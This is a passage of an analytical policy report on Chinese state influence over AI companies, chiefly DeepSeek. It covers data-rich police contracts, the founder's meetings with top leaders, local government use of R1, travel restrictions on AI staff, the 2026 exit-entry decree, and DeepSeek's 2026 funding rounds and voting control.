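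The difficulty is that companies that win police contracts are probably better than those that don't. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared winners with one another. They called a contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (an administrative area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) that had bought more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median. Then they asked whether output rose more after a data-rich first contract than after a data-poor one. Their model is:

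y(i,t) = Σ β₁(T) · T(i,t) · Data(i) + Σ β₂(T) · T(i,t) + α(t) + γ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the total number of commercial products that company i has registered by half-year t. The T terms mark the number of half-years before or after the company's first contract. Data equals 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. α captures whatever affects all companies in a given period, γ captures permanent differences between companies, and ε is the error. The coefficients β₂ track output around a data-poor contract, and β₁ is the extra output that comes with more data.

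After one year, companies with data-rich contracts had registered about 1.0 more commercial products than companies with data-poor contracts. After three years the difference was about 1.9 products, equal to 20.2 percent of the data-rich group's output before the contract. That group's government software output also rose, by 2.9 products or 51.9 percent, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. Even the companies with data-poor contracts registered about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, compared with roughly 7.7 for the data-rich group.

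The estimate is fairly imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products at three years, and the effect at eighteen months is too small to distinguish from zero. A registered product may also be trivial or unprofitable, although the result holds for major releases alone. The sorting by customer was correct about 72 percent of the time.

The causal claim holds up well against the obvious objections. The companies that got data-rich contracts were older and better funded, but their output was not growing faster than the others' in the two years before the contract. Political connections could produce the same pattern if they helped companies more in cities with many cameras. But the effect remained when Beraja and colleagues excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and then when they excluded every contract from a company's home province.

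This suggests that the access to surveillance systems SenseTime received with its title was valuable. It also suggests that companies did not need the title, since hundreds outside the national team won police contracts. Beraja and colleagues add that giving data to particular companies could discourage others from entering the market.

The finding carries over poorly to language models. It depends on state-held data that has no good private substitute and that a company can get only through a contract. Language models learn mostly from text and code that anyone can collect from the internet. Beraja and colleagues suggest that satellite and health data might have the same effect as police video, but they do not test language models. A lab building a medical or legal model might well gain from hospital or court records. For a general-purpose lab, the scarce input is computing power, so a comparable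 study would have to examine who gets subsidised processors.

### Liang Wenfeng's invitations

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's draft annual work report. Liang was one of nine people the organisers asked to speak, according to *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, a Reuters profile in Business Recorder. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* identifies him as the only person there from a language-model company and reports that DeepSeek had released R1 around noon that day. The other guests included two senior bankers, the party secretary of Zhejiang University and a world-champion gymnast.

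The official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), mentions neither Liang nor his company. But *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), published by the government of his home city, Hangzhou, includes a picture of him speaking, taken from state television, and praises an earlier DeepSeek model, V2, for starting a price war.

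The date matters for any theory that success at the frontier attracts the state's attention. In the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), Singer and Sheehan write that DeepSeek's success seems to have surprised China's leaders, who then invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings. That fits the later meetings, but the premier's office must have invited Liang before R1 was released and a week before the model sent American technology shares tumbling. Someone in Beijing already thought DeepSeek was worth hearing from, presumably because of V2 and its successor.

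Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, suggested in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) that government ties could explain how a start-up with 1 million yuan ($138,000) in 2023 had become a global challenger so quickly. That sum understates DeepSeek's resources, because its rich parent company, High-Flyer, had already paid for its chips. High-Flyer's backing explains the speed of DeepSeek's rise at least as well as government ties do.

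Liang's second invitation came from Xi Jinping, who met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February. Six of them gave speeches: the heads of Huawei, Xiaomi, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor and the robot maker Unitree. Liang attended but did not speak, according to the official account that Gordon cites. Huawei and Xiaomi had been on the 2019 list, so the old champions had largely kept their standing. Chinese commentators drew up seating charts to work out who was in favour.

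Xi had reasons for the meeting that had little to do with AI. The economy was weak, and the United States had just imposed a new tariff. He told the entrepreneurs that the party's policies toward private business "cannot and will not be changed", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Analysts took the meeting as a symbolic end to the crackdown on technology companies. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, thinks it was also meant to show that private companies were driving innovation in chips, AI and robotics. DeepSeek and Unitree were useful for that purpose.

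Premier Li held the same kind of meeting in January 2026, and this time the AI founder among the nine speakers was Yan Junjie of MiniMax. His company had listed in Hong Kong ten days earlier and earned over 70 percent of its revenue abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*. Two meetings are not much of a pattern, but they make the invitation look more like one given each year to a promising AI company than a sign of special status for DeepSeek.

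Companies could apparently decline invitations from lower-ranking officials. Four days before Xi's meeting, the party secretary of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, held a meeting for local technology companies. Alibaba's cloud business and Unitree attended, but DeepSeek did not. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, guessed in *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) that DeepSeek had declined, because it could not imagine the province leaving the company out. It suggested that DeepSeek did so because it mainly lacked computing power, which provincial officials could not supply.

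### Local governments adopt R1

By then local governments were already installing DeepSeek's models. Shenzhen's Longgang district put R1 on its own systems in early February for more than 20,000 civil servants (China Daily, 2025). *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025) reports that Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced 70 "digital employees" for 240 kinds of government task. The party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, told senior officials to study such models and use them in making decisions, according to *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (The Star, 2025).

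At least eight cities had announced DeepSeek services by mid-February, according to China Services Info's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*. By early March, the Chinese think tank Zhiding had counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed the model, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. In Guiyang, for example, the report says deployment started with a chatbot for questions about city services, a telephone hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services.

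Some of the reported benefits are hard to attribute to DeepSeek. Guangzhou said waiting times on its complaints hotline had fallen by 43 percent, but it had added DeepSeek "and other new technologies" at the same time, and no comparison separates their effects.

There is less evidence about state-owned companies. The Jamestown Foundation mentions China's ports, which are mostly state-owned, among the early users of generative AI. The better-known corporate adopters of early 2025, such as BYD, Baidu and Tencent, were private.

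Singer and Sheehan write that the leadership encouraged local deployment of DeepSeek. Jamestown describes local agencies as the pioneers and notes that the central government had not announced whether it would use DeepSeek itself. The two accounts are compatible. A mayor who had seen Liang on television with the premier could infer approval without a written order, and a DeepSeek chatbot cost little and made a local government look both modern and patriotic.

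Cities could adopt R1 cheaply because they could download it and hire a contractor to install it without ever dealing with DeepSeek. Unlike the face-recognition companies, which benefited from police contracts, DeepSeek may earn nothing from a city that runs the model on its own servers, and it doesn't see the data. The instructions in Zhengzhou bound the city's officials, not the company, so they were not state direction of DeepSeek.

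### The "national treasure"

The phrase "national treasure", which many articles say the Chinese government uses for DeepSeek, appears to come from Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu, two reporters at the US-based outlet The Information. Their article, *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, opens by saying that DeepSeek's fame had earned it "a status akin to national treasure in China", and does not attribute the phrase to anyone.

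The claim became more definite as other outlets repeated it. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*, which draws on the same reporting, says that Xi's administration "has even labelled" the company a national treasure. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* says only that "some reports suggest" the leadership used the term. Neither article attributes it to a named official, a speech or a document. They are therefore not evidence that an official used the phrase, though one may have done so in Chinese.

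The mistake matters because an official label would imply that the state had granted DeepSeek a defined status, as it had for members of the national team. DeepSeek got publicity, a chance to speak to the premier, a seat at a meeting with Xi, and many government users who did not need to pay it. It may also have gained some political protection and found it easier to attract investors and recruits, though nobody has measured either effect. There is no sign that the meetings of early 2025 brought it money, chips or privileged data. State investment came only with its funding round in 2026.

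The demands on DeepSeek were never published, unlike the science ministry's terms. Within weeks of Xi's meeting, The Information reported two restrictions and attributed both to the company's new fame. Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, which is plainly state direction. The Information's sources said that company executives had also restricted foreign travel by some of the staff who develop its models. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the idea for the travel restriction came from DeepSeek's management or the government.

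## Limits on foreign travel by AI staff

Others in Chinese AI were warned about travel before DeepSeek's engineers were. Shortly before The Information's article on DeepSeek, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Bloomberg has since published two reports of stricter measures, and a new regulation on leaving and entering China has taken effect. The press reports all rely on unnamed sources. The measures they describe range from advice about one country to permission for a child's holiday, but later articles have often treated them as the same.

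### Warnings and passports in 2025

The Journal published its report on 28 February 2025, less than six weeks after R1's release. Officials worried that experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress while travelling, according to a summary in the Taipei Times (2025). They also feared that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done with Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada detained in 2018 at Washington's request. Another concern was that American companies might acquire valuable technology. The advice also covered travel to America's allies and applied to other sensitive industries besides AI, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Executives were to make such trips only when absolutely necessary.

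The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang (GZERO Media, 2025). They were not a ban, so a researcher could formally ignore them, but few founders would want to risk disregarding official advice of this kind.

In March 2025 The Information, citing three sources, reported that DeepSeek was restricting employees' travel. According to NDTV's summary, High-Flyer was keeping key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200. Nobody has said how many passports High-Flyer held, but it was probably well under a hundred, since the restriction applied only to some of the research staff.

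The Information attributed the travel limit to DeepSeek's executives, not the government, but other outlets soon confused the two. On 22 March, The Asia Business Daily began its article by saying that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, although it named High-Flyer two sentences later.

The start date of DeepSeek's controls has also been misreported. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, says they began "earlier this year", but also places them shortly after R1's release, which means March 2025. Fourteen months passed between the report about DeepSeek's passports and the first report of a wider approval requirement. The error makes the controls look like a single campaign that spread from DeepSeek to the rest of the industry within a few months.

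High-Flyer had its own reasons to keep its engineers in China. A very small team had just made it famous, and competitors abroad could offer that team a great deal of money. But private companies don't normally collect passports to keep their staff, though state-owned companies do collect them, and High-Flyer began doing so within weeks of officials warning the whole industry about foreign travel. That makes it hard to believe that officials played no part. They may have asked for the measure, or DeepSeek's management may have guessed what they wanted, which Nye and Sun call proactive alignment. No source has said which, so it has not been established that the state directed DeepSeek to collect passports.

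### Prior approval in 2026

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies were requiring some AI professionals in private companies to get permission before going abroad. ThePrint republished the report as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Bloomberg named two employers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and said that the people informed so far included start-up founders, researchers and executives. If the report is right, this is a clear case of state direction, because private companies now need official approval to send some of their own staff abroad.

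Bloomberg's sources said that the authorities were adding people to the list individually, based on how important they judged each person to be to the country and not just on rank or employer. A junior researcher with rare skills could therefore be listed even if his department head was not. Some private-sector engineers had already been reporting their foreign trips to the authorities "for some time", without necessarily needing consent. The change for them was that they had to ask permission.

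Bloomberg could not determine how many people the requirement covered or which jobs it might extend to next. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. Some retellings were much more definite. The Next Web wrote that senior researchers were surrendering their passports to their employers and that the affected group was growing to several thousand. Bloomberg's article makes neither claim, and it mentions the holding of passports only in connection with state-owned companies and party officials.

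The report came two months after the Financial Times wrote that the authorities had barred two founders of the start-up Manus from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said that the plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily linked to Manus, though many articles treat the two events as one story. Officials were investigating the Manus founders over a particular deal, whereas an Alibaba engineer on the approval list need not have done anything wrong.

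Four months later, on 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also needed permission even for short trips abroad. Agencies had recently begun to explain the broader limits to well-known founders and to the heads of companies that officials consider strategically important. Two people said that officials had told several specialists about the rule on relatives, and Beijing planned to lengthen the list over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), an article for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, noted that the measures were not a total ban. It remained unclear whether the rule on relatives covered the families of all restricted staff.

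The obvious purpose of covering relatives is to make it harder for a whole family to settle abroad. A founder whose wife and children stay in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come back. Bloomberg's sources spoke only of keeping knowledge and sensitive information from reaching the United States, but an employee's teenage child is unlikely to pass on either.

Most of the dozens of articles about these controls repeat Bloomberg and add no evidence, but Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) has its own source, an executive at a well-known Chinese maker of AI chips. He said that his company's staff with access to secrets, himself included, had been under exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. His wife and children could travel as before, he said, and his children could still apply to study abroad. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg,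 which wrote only of certain executives, but it suggests that in late September the rule on families was still far from universal.

Three news organisations found sources for travel limits at private AI companies, and a fourth found a source for limits at a chipmaker. Their accounts are broadly consistent and describe measures that became stricter over about eighteen months. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because confirming such a rule would annoy officials and frighten recruits, while a company that denied it might be lying or might not know. Some people at DeepSeek and Alibaba probably now need official permission to travel abroad. We don't know how many do, which agency decides, or how often it refuses.

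### The exit-entry regulation

The government has also published a rule, which many articles confuse with the approval lists. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved it on 29 June 2026, and Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July as Decree No. 841, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). It has been in force since 15 September. Most of its nineteen articles do not concern technology. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), emphasised safety warnings for tourists and the regulation of visa agents, and did not mention AI or exports.

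Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026, translated by the newsletter Sinocism) matters for AI labs because it lets the commerce ministry or another competent department of the State Council forbid the exit of a Chinese citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article also provides for exit bans of six months to three years for passport fraud and for crimes committed abroad, but it states no time limit for the ban on technology offenders.

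Article 6 requires the authority imposing a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, the legal basis and how to challenge the decision. The authority may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because the technology clause exists to protect national security, officials could probably invoke the exception in most cases involving a frontier lab.

The rule allows exit bans only after a violation, so it is narrower than press reports suggested. AFP, in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), described "sweeping travel restrictions", with exit bans for people whom officials deem to endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that a violation is required. They say the authorities may not stop a person from leaving solely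 because of his occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval.

CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, disagrees with Song and Guan. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), it reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even if the person has not broken a specific rule. The wording better supports Song and Guan's reading, but the disagreement has little practical importance because officials could already use an older law to keep a DeepSeek engineer in China before the new decree. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets State Council departments bar the exit of any citizen who they think may endanger national security and interests.

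The decree and the approval lists therefore differ on almost every point:

| | Exit ban under Article 4 | Approval list as Bloomberg describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A breach of technology or export rules that may endanger security | The person's importance to the country |
| Effect | The person may not leave | The person may leave with permission |
| Who decides | Commerce ministry or another State Council department | Unnamed government agencies |
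| Duration | No stated limit | Unknown |
| Notice | In writing, with security exceptions | Officials inform people privately |
| Relatives | Not covered unless they break a rule themselves | Some spouses and children |

Bloomberg described the lists in May, two months before the government published the decree, so the decree can't have been their legal basis at the start. No official has said what that basis is, and Song and Guan's account of how officials' travel works suggests that there may not be a formal one. An employer's approval procedure, or its custody of passports, is an internal matter. Border officers can stop a traveller only after a competent authority has imposed a ban and notified them. On that reading, an engineer who ignored the approval list might still be able to leave the country if he had his passport and was willing to risk his career.

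The decree may have more effect on how companies treat their staff. Song and Guan advise technology companies to include foreign travel in their export-control procedures, with written records and pre-departure checks for core technical employees. They warn that talking to someone abroad, accessing a server remotely or carrying a laptop out of the country might count as a transfer of controlled technology. They name AI among the fields that need special attention, along with situations such as a core team relocating or an employee joining a foreign competitor. A cautious company that follows this advice will limit travel without any official asking it to. It will also become harder to tell whether the employer or the state decided to restrict travel, which was already difficult at DeepSeek in 2025.

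China's outbound-investment rules also apply to the company directly. Since 1 July 2026, they have restricted "dispatching technical personnel across borders" in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. This restriction would apply to a lab that tried to get around an export ban by sending engineers to a foreign office instead of code.

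### Comparison with older limits

China restricted the travel of important people long before it had frontier AI labs. According to Bloomberg, it has for years limited foreign trips by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies. State companies hold their senior executives' passports. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that employers may also keep the passports of academics and public employees.

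The older restrictions sometimes affected families too, 吳 (2026) writes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. Some officials must also report when a spouse or child moves abroad or takes another nationality, according to Song and Guan. In 2026, the government applied such rules for the first time to people who work for private companies and hold no public office.

Officials and state executives face travel limits because their posts give them control of public money and knowledge of the party's business. Managers of state companies have to hand over their passports even if the company is failing. Nuclear scientists face limits because of what they know, whether or not they have achieved anything spectacular. The AI list emphasizes individuals and their importance, which looks much more like the treatment of nuclear scientists.

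This is hard to reconcile with the theory that Chinese success at the frontier leads to state control, most clearly in the case of chips. China's chipmakers trail their American competitors, yet Bloomberg's September report covers chip executives as well as AI ones, and Sing Tao's source says his company's restrictions are several years old. If he is right, they probably predate R1. He is only one anonymous executive, and his colleagues with access to secrets may fall under ordinary secrecy rules that apply in any industry. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if officials were guarding every field in which China competes with the United States, whether or not it is doing well. The fear of another Meng Wanzhou also fits this explanation, since it has nothing to do with how good a company's models are.

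Strategic importance cannot fully explain the limits. The government declared AI a national priority in 2017, and DeepSeek had a strong model in 2024, but reports of limits on staff at language-model companies begin only after R1. One reason may be that the older controls worked through institutions. Much of China's best AI talent emerged after ChatGPT, as Bloomberg points out, and mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups, where no personnel department was collecting passports for the state. Officials also may not have known which young engineers mattered until a model made them famous.

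Success would then matter less than the theory claims. Rivalry with the United States would determine which fields officials control, and success would help them decide whom to restrict within those fields. Niusha Shafiabady, an AI researcher at Australian Catholic University, suggested something similar to Information Age, saying that China's restrictions might reflect an effort to protect capabilities it already has, not just to catch up.

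The order in which the labs came under control fits the success theory better. DeepSeek was the first lab that any outlet named, in March 2025, and one of only two that Bloomberg named in 2026. But as far as anyone knows, its own executives imposed the first limit, and journalists are more likely to find and publish a story about a famous company. None of the reports includes the most useful evidence, which is whether engineers at weaker labs such as StepFun need the same permission to travel as DeepSeek's. A lab's success matters a great deal if they can travel freely and little if they need that permission.

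The travel limits are evidence against the idea that the best labs can bargain with the state for better terms. Bloomberg describes restrictions on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are among the companies the state most needs. These companies may win concessions on money or model releases, but they don't seem to have won any on travel. They may not have tried very hard, because a rule that stops engineers from leaving for foreign competitors also benefits their employers.

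### Effects on recruitment and research

Most of what analysts say about the effects is prediction. Bloomberg wrote that the limits could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Engineers with international ambitions might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good. Officials choose whom to restrict by importance, so an engineer who isn't yet important enough for the list can go abroad freely but may lose that freedom after a promotion or a successful model. Engineers who want to leave therefore have a reason to go before doing their best work.

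The restrictions also affect Chinese researchers abroad who are considering going home. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home in recent years, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys". The restrictions did not surprise him, given that American companies were offering pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A Chinese researcher in California considering a job at DeepSeek now has to weigh the chance that he, and perhaps his children, will need permission to return to California to visit friends.

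The Next Web expects the limits to complicate international collaboration, which it calls a historical strength of Chinese academic work on AI. This is plausible for conferences, where people learn about unpublished results and look for jobs. The limits matter less for the models themselves, since the labs can still publish papers and open weights from Hangzhou or Beijing.

The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, but this figure is not evidence that the travel limits have had an effect. Most of that period came before any of the reported limits on private AI staff, and the figure, as the article gives it, does not separate Chinese researchers from others. American visa policy, better jobs in China and the pandemic could all have contributed. A better test would compare people covered by the limits with people who are not,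 for example by checking whether senior authors at DeepSeek and Alibaba have stopped appearing in person at foreign conferences while their junior colleagues still go.

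## Who owns and controls DeepSeek

Company registry records and leaks indicate that state investors have supplied about 19 percent of the money DeepSeek has raised and own about 5 percent of the company. The only state investor reported to have a vote holds about 0.4 percent. China's company registry publishes shareholders' names and the size of their stakes, but not what they paid or what they can veto, so journalists depend on leaks for those details.

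### High-Flyer's money and Zhejiang's screening

High-Flyer alone financed DeepSeek until the spring of 2026, so until then officials could not influence the lab by investing in a funding round or by pressuring outside investors.

The first known official step concerning DeepSeek's ownership was Zhejiang's screening of potential investors, which The Information reported in March 2025. Even if officials turned nobody away, the company's managers could no longer decide for themselves which investors to talk to. This probably made little difference to them at the time, because Liang wasn't looking for investors, and so many people wanted to meet him after R1 that he may have welcomed the help. No report names an investor that Zhejiang rejected, and nobody has said whether the screening was still going on when DeepSeek began to raise money a year later. National planners restricted American investment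 in other labs that spring, but accounts of DeepSeek's 2026 rounds mention only the company's vetting of investors.

Liang increased his direct stake in DeepSeek before admitting outside investors. In April 2026 he put in new capital of his own, which raised the company's registered capital by half. (Registered capital is the nominal sum from which a Chinese company calculates its shareholdings, and DeepSeek's is tiny compared with what investors pay.) His direct stake rose from about 1 percent to 34 percent, and his direct and indirect holdings together came to about 84 percent, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. In July Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, still described DeepSeek as owned by High-Flyer, although Liang by then held about a third of it directly.

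### The June 2026 round

In mid-April DeepSeek was discussing raising $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By 22 April Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the "Big Fund", which has financed China's chip industry since 2014, was in talks to lead the round at about $45 billion. The Next Web presented the investment as settled in its headline, but noted in the article that the deal had not closed. It called the investment the clearest sign yet that Beijing had chosen DeepSeek as one of its central bets in AI.

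Jiang and Chen reported in June that Liang himself was the round's largest backer, contributing about 20 billion yuan of a total of more than 50 billion. The state investor was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the National AI Fund), which put in only about 1 billion yuan, or 2 percent of the total. The Big Fund did not lead the round, and Alibaba does not appear among the investors.

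Most of the money went through a new limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which bought shares in DeepSeek. The investors are its limited partners, who supply money and share in the profits but do not manage it. The general partner, which runs it, is Hangzhou Chengce, a consulting company 99 percent owned by Liang. Tencent therefore has a claim on part of what Chengli's DeepSeek shares earn, but Liang's company decides how Chengli votes. The investors also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner.

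东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), a report on the registry records in July, puts Chengli's stake in DeepSeek at about 8.52 percent. Tencent had just over a third of Chengli, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund had about 17 percent. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com had about 10 percent each, and investment firms had most of the rest. The National AI Fund was the only outside investor to hold its stake in DeepSeek directly, at about 0.28 percent, and it kept its vote.

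It is less clear how Liang's own 20 billion yuan entered the company. The outside investors' shares of Chengli already add up to almost 100 percent, and the only new shareholders that appeared in July were Chengli and the National AI Fund. He may have invested the money through the April capital increase, though this is a guess. If so, he paid 20 billion yuan for a third of the company, which values it at 60 billion yuan ($9 billion), close to the price under discussion in mid-April and far below what Tencent paid. The June round would then have been about 31 billion yuan of outside money, with 3 percent of that coming from the state.

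The valuation is also somewhat uncertain. Jiang and Chen's source put it at about 400 billion yuan, at which 1 billion yuan buys 0.25 percent of the company. The registry's figure of 0.28 percent suggests a lower valuation. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the fund paid about 980 million yuan, which for 0.28 percent implies a valuation of about 350 billion. Tencent's reported payment of 10 billion yuan for a third of Chengli's stake implies nearly the same valuation. A valuation of 350 billion yuan also matches the bottom of the $52 billion to $59 billion range that *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) took from Reuters. On any of these figures, the state fund bought between a quarter and a third of one percent of DeepSeek.

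### The October 2026 round

DeepSeek was back in the market within weeks. Fan and Li reported that it wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, at a valuation of at least 480 billion before counting the new money. In late July it told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal. One reason, their sources said, was Liang's frustration that a purported transcript of his remarks to the first investors had spread online. (In it he reportedly talked about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg could not verify it.)

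The talks later resumed. Reports from the autumn put the round's initial target at 50 billion yuan, well above Fan and Li's minimum. DeepSeek doubled the target, partly because chip prices were rising and partly to build reserves in case the AI boom ended, and raised about 105.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's valuation after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and calls the round the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount raised.

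The state's contribution grew much more than the round did. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* revealed that the investors included some of China's "most powerful state-backed institutions". State-owned investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in June, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site 智东西. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, the investment bank CICC and the broker Citic Securities, which each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The National AI Fund invested another 1 billion yuan.

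This figure can be checked against the registry. The second round used a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, and 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) lists the shares of its 31 new partners. Tencent has 9.5653 percent of Chengyan and reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, so the whole partnership must have put in about 104.5 billion. On that basis, China Mobile and Citic Securities, with 7.6522 percent each, paid about 8 billion yuan apiece. A fund linked to China Life paid 5 billion, China Telecom 3 billion and two CICC vehicles 2 billion together. With the National AI Fund's contribution, this comes to about 27 billion, or 26 percent of the round. The total reaches 27 percent only if it includes a fund linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC, which paid about 1.7 billion. The leaked figures and the public records agree closely, which is good evidence that both are right.

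The exact share depends on which investors are counted, because some partners are funds with investors of their own. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, one such fund, from the firm Monolith, invested about 7.5 billion yuan and took money from 13 listed companies, including a mining group and a chain of tea shops. State money could have reached DeepSeek through such funds without being counted in the 27 percent.

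郑 writes that the new state investors have no votes, because the second round kept the first round's separation of money from voting rights. The records of the partnership, Chengyan, support this. Chengce had supplied 83.33 percent of Chengyan's capital before the investors joined and held only 0.0001 percent afterwards, but it remained the general partner and kept Chengyan's 17.265 percent of DeepSeek's votes. China Mobile, like Tencent, accepted a stake without voting rights.

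The National AI Fund almost certainly bought shares directly again, rather than through Chengyan, although no report says so directly. It is not one of Chengyan's 31 partners. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan in the round, and Chengyan took 3,438,974 yuan of that, so somebody else must have taken the remaining 32,237. At the price Chengyan's partners paid, that remainder would have cost about 980 million yuan, the amount 郑 says the fund paid in June. If the new shares carry the same rights as the old ones, the fund can vote them too.

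### Money, shares, votes and special rights

State investors supplied about 19 percent of the money DeepSeek raised across the two rounds, or about 29.5 billion of 156.5 billion yuan. They put in about 1 billion yuan in the first round and about 28.5 billion in the second. Their share is 22 percent if Liang's own 20 billion is excluded. These percentages measure funding rather than ownership, so they don't show that the state owns a fifth of DeepSeek.

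The state owns only a small part of DeepSeek, because investors bought new shares in a company that was already worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Most of the shares still belong to the people who held them before June. State investors hold about 26.5 percent of Chengyan, a partnership that owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, which gives them about 4.6 percent of the company. The National AI Fund's first stake shrank from 0.28 to about 0.23 percent when the second round increased the number of shares, and the fund appears to have bought another 0.16 percent.

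| | Money put in, both rounds | Share of all money raised | Share of DeepSeek | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 billion yuan | 13% | about 67% | his own and both partnerships' |
| Tencent | about 20 billion yuan | 13% | about 4% | none |
| State investors in Chengyan | about 27.7 billion yuan | 18% | about 4.6% | none |
| National AI Fund | about 2 billion yuan | 1% | about 0.4% | about 0.4% |

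(The shares of the company are estimates from the registry's percentages, except for Liang's, which is a published calculation.)

Liang and Tencent invested the same amount, but Liang already owned most of the company. Tencent bought its shares at the market price, and Liang controls the votes attached to them.

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), whose title says that Liang keeps absolute control, gives an estimate of 67.42 percent for his holding after the second round. This is higher than expected from the earlier estimate of 84 percent, which the two rounds should have reduced to about 63. Either he acquired more shares in between or the two calculations treat his indirect holdings differently. On either estimate, he controls the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires to change a company's articles of association or its capital. A holding of 63 percent would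 fall short by itself, but he also controls the votes of the two partnerships, which together hold another 24 percent. This possibly gives him around 90 percent of the votes.

A small stake can carry special rights. The state's 1 percent holdings in ByteDance and Weibo came with board seats, and a shareholder with 0.4 percent could have a veto over a foreign listing or the sale of the company, for example, if the other shareholders had agreed to it. No report describes such a right for the National AI Fund. Accounts of the June round mention only that it invested directly and kept its voting rights, as an ordinary shareholder would. On present evidence, its stake is therefore not a golden share.

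### Two readings of one arrangement

The Decoder and others presented the state fund's vote as the striking exception in the June deal. The fund was the only outside investor to get a vote, although Tencent paid ten times as much. On this reading, the vote shows that Liang could impose his terms on China's richest companies but not on the central government, and being a shareholder gives the state a formal position from which to ask for more.

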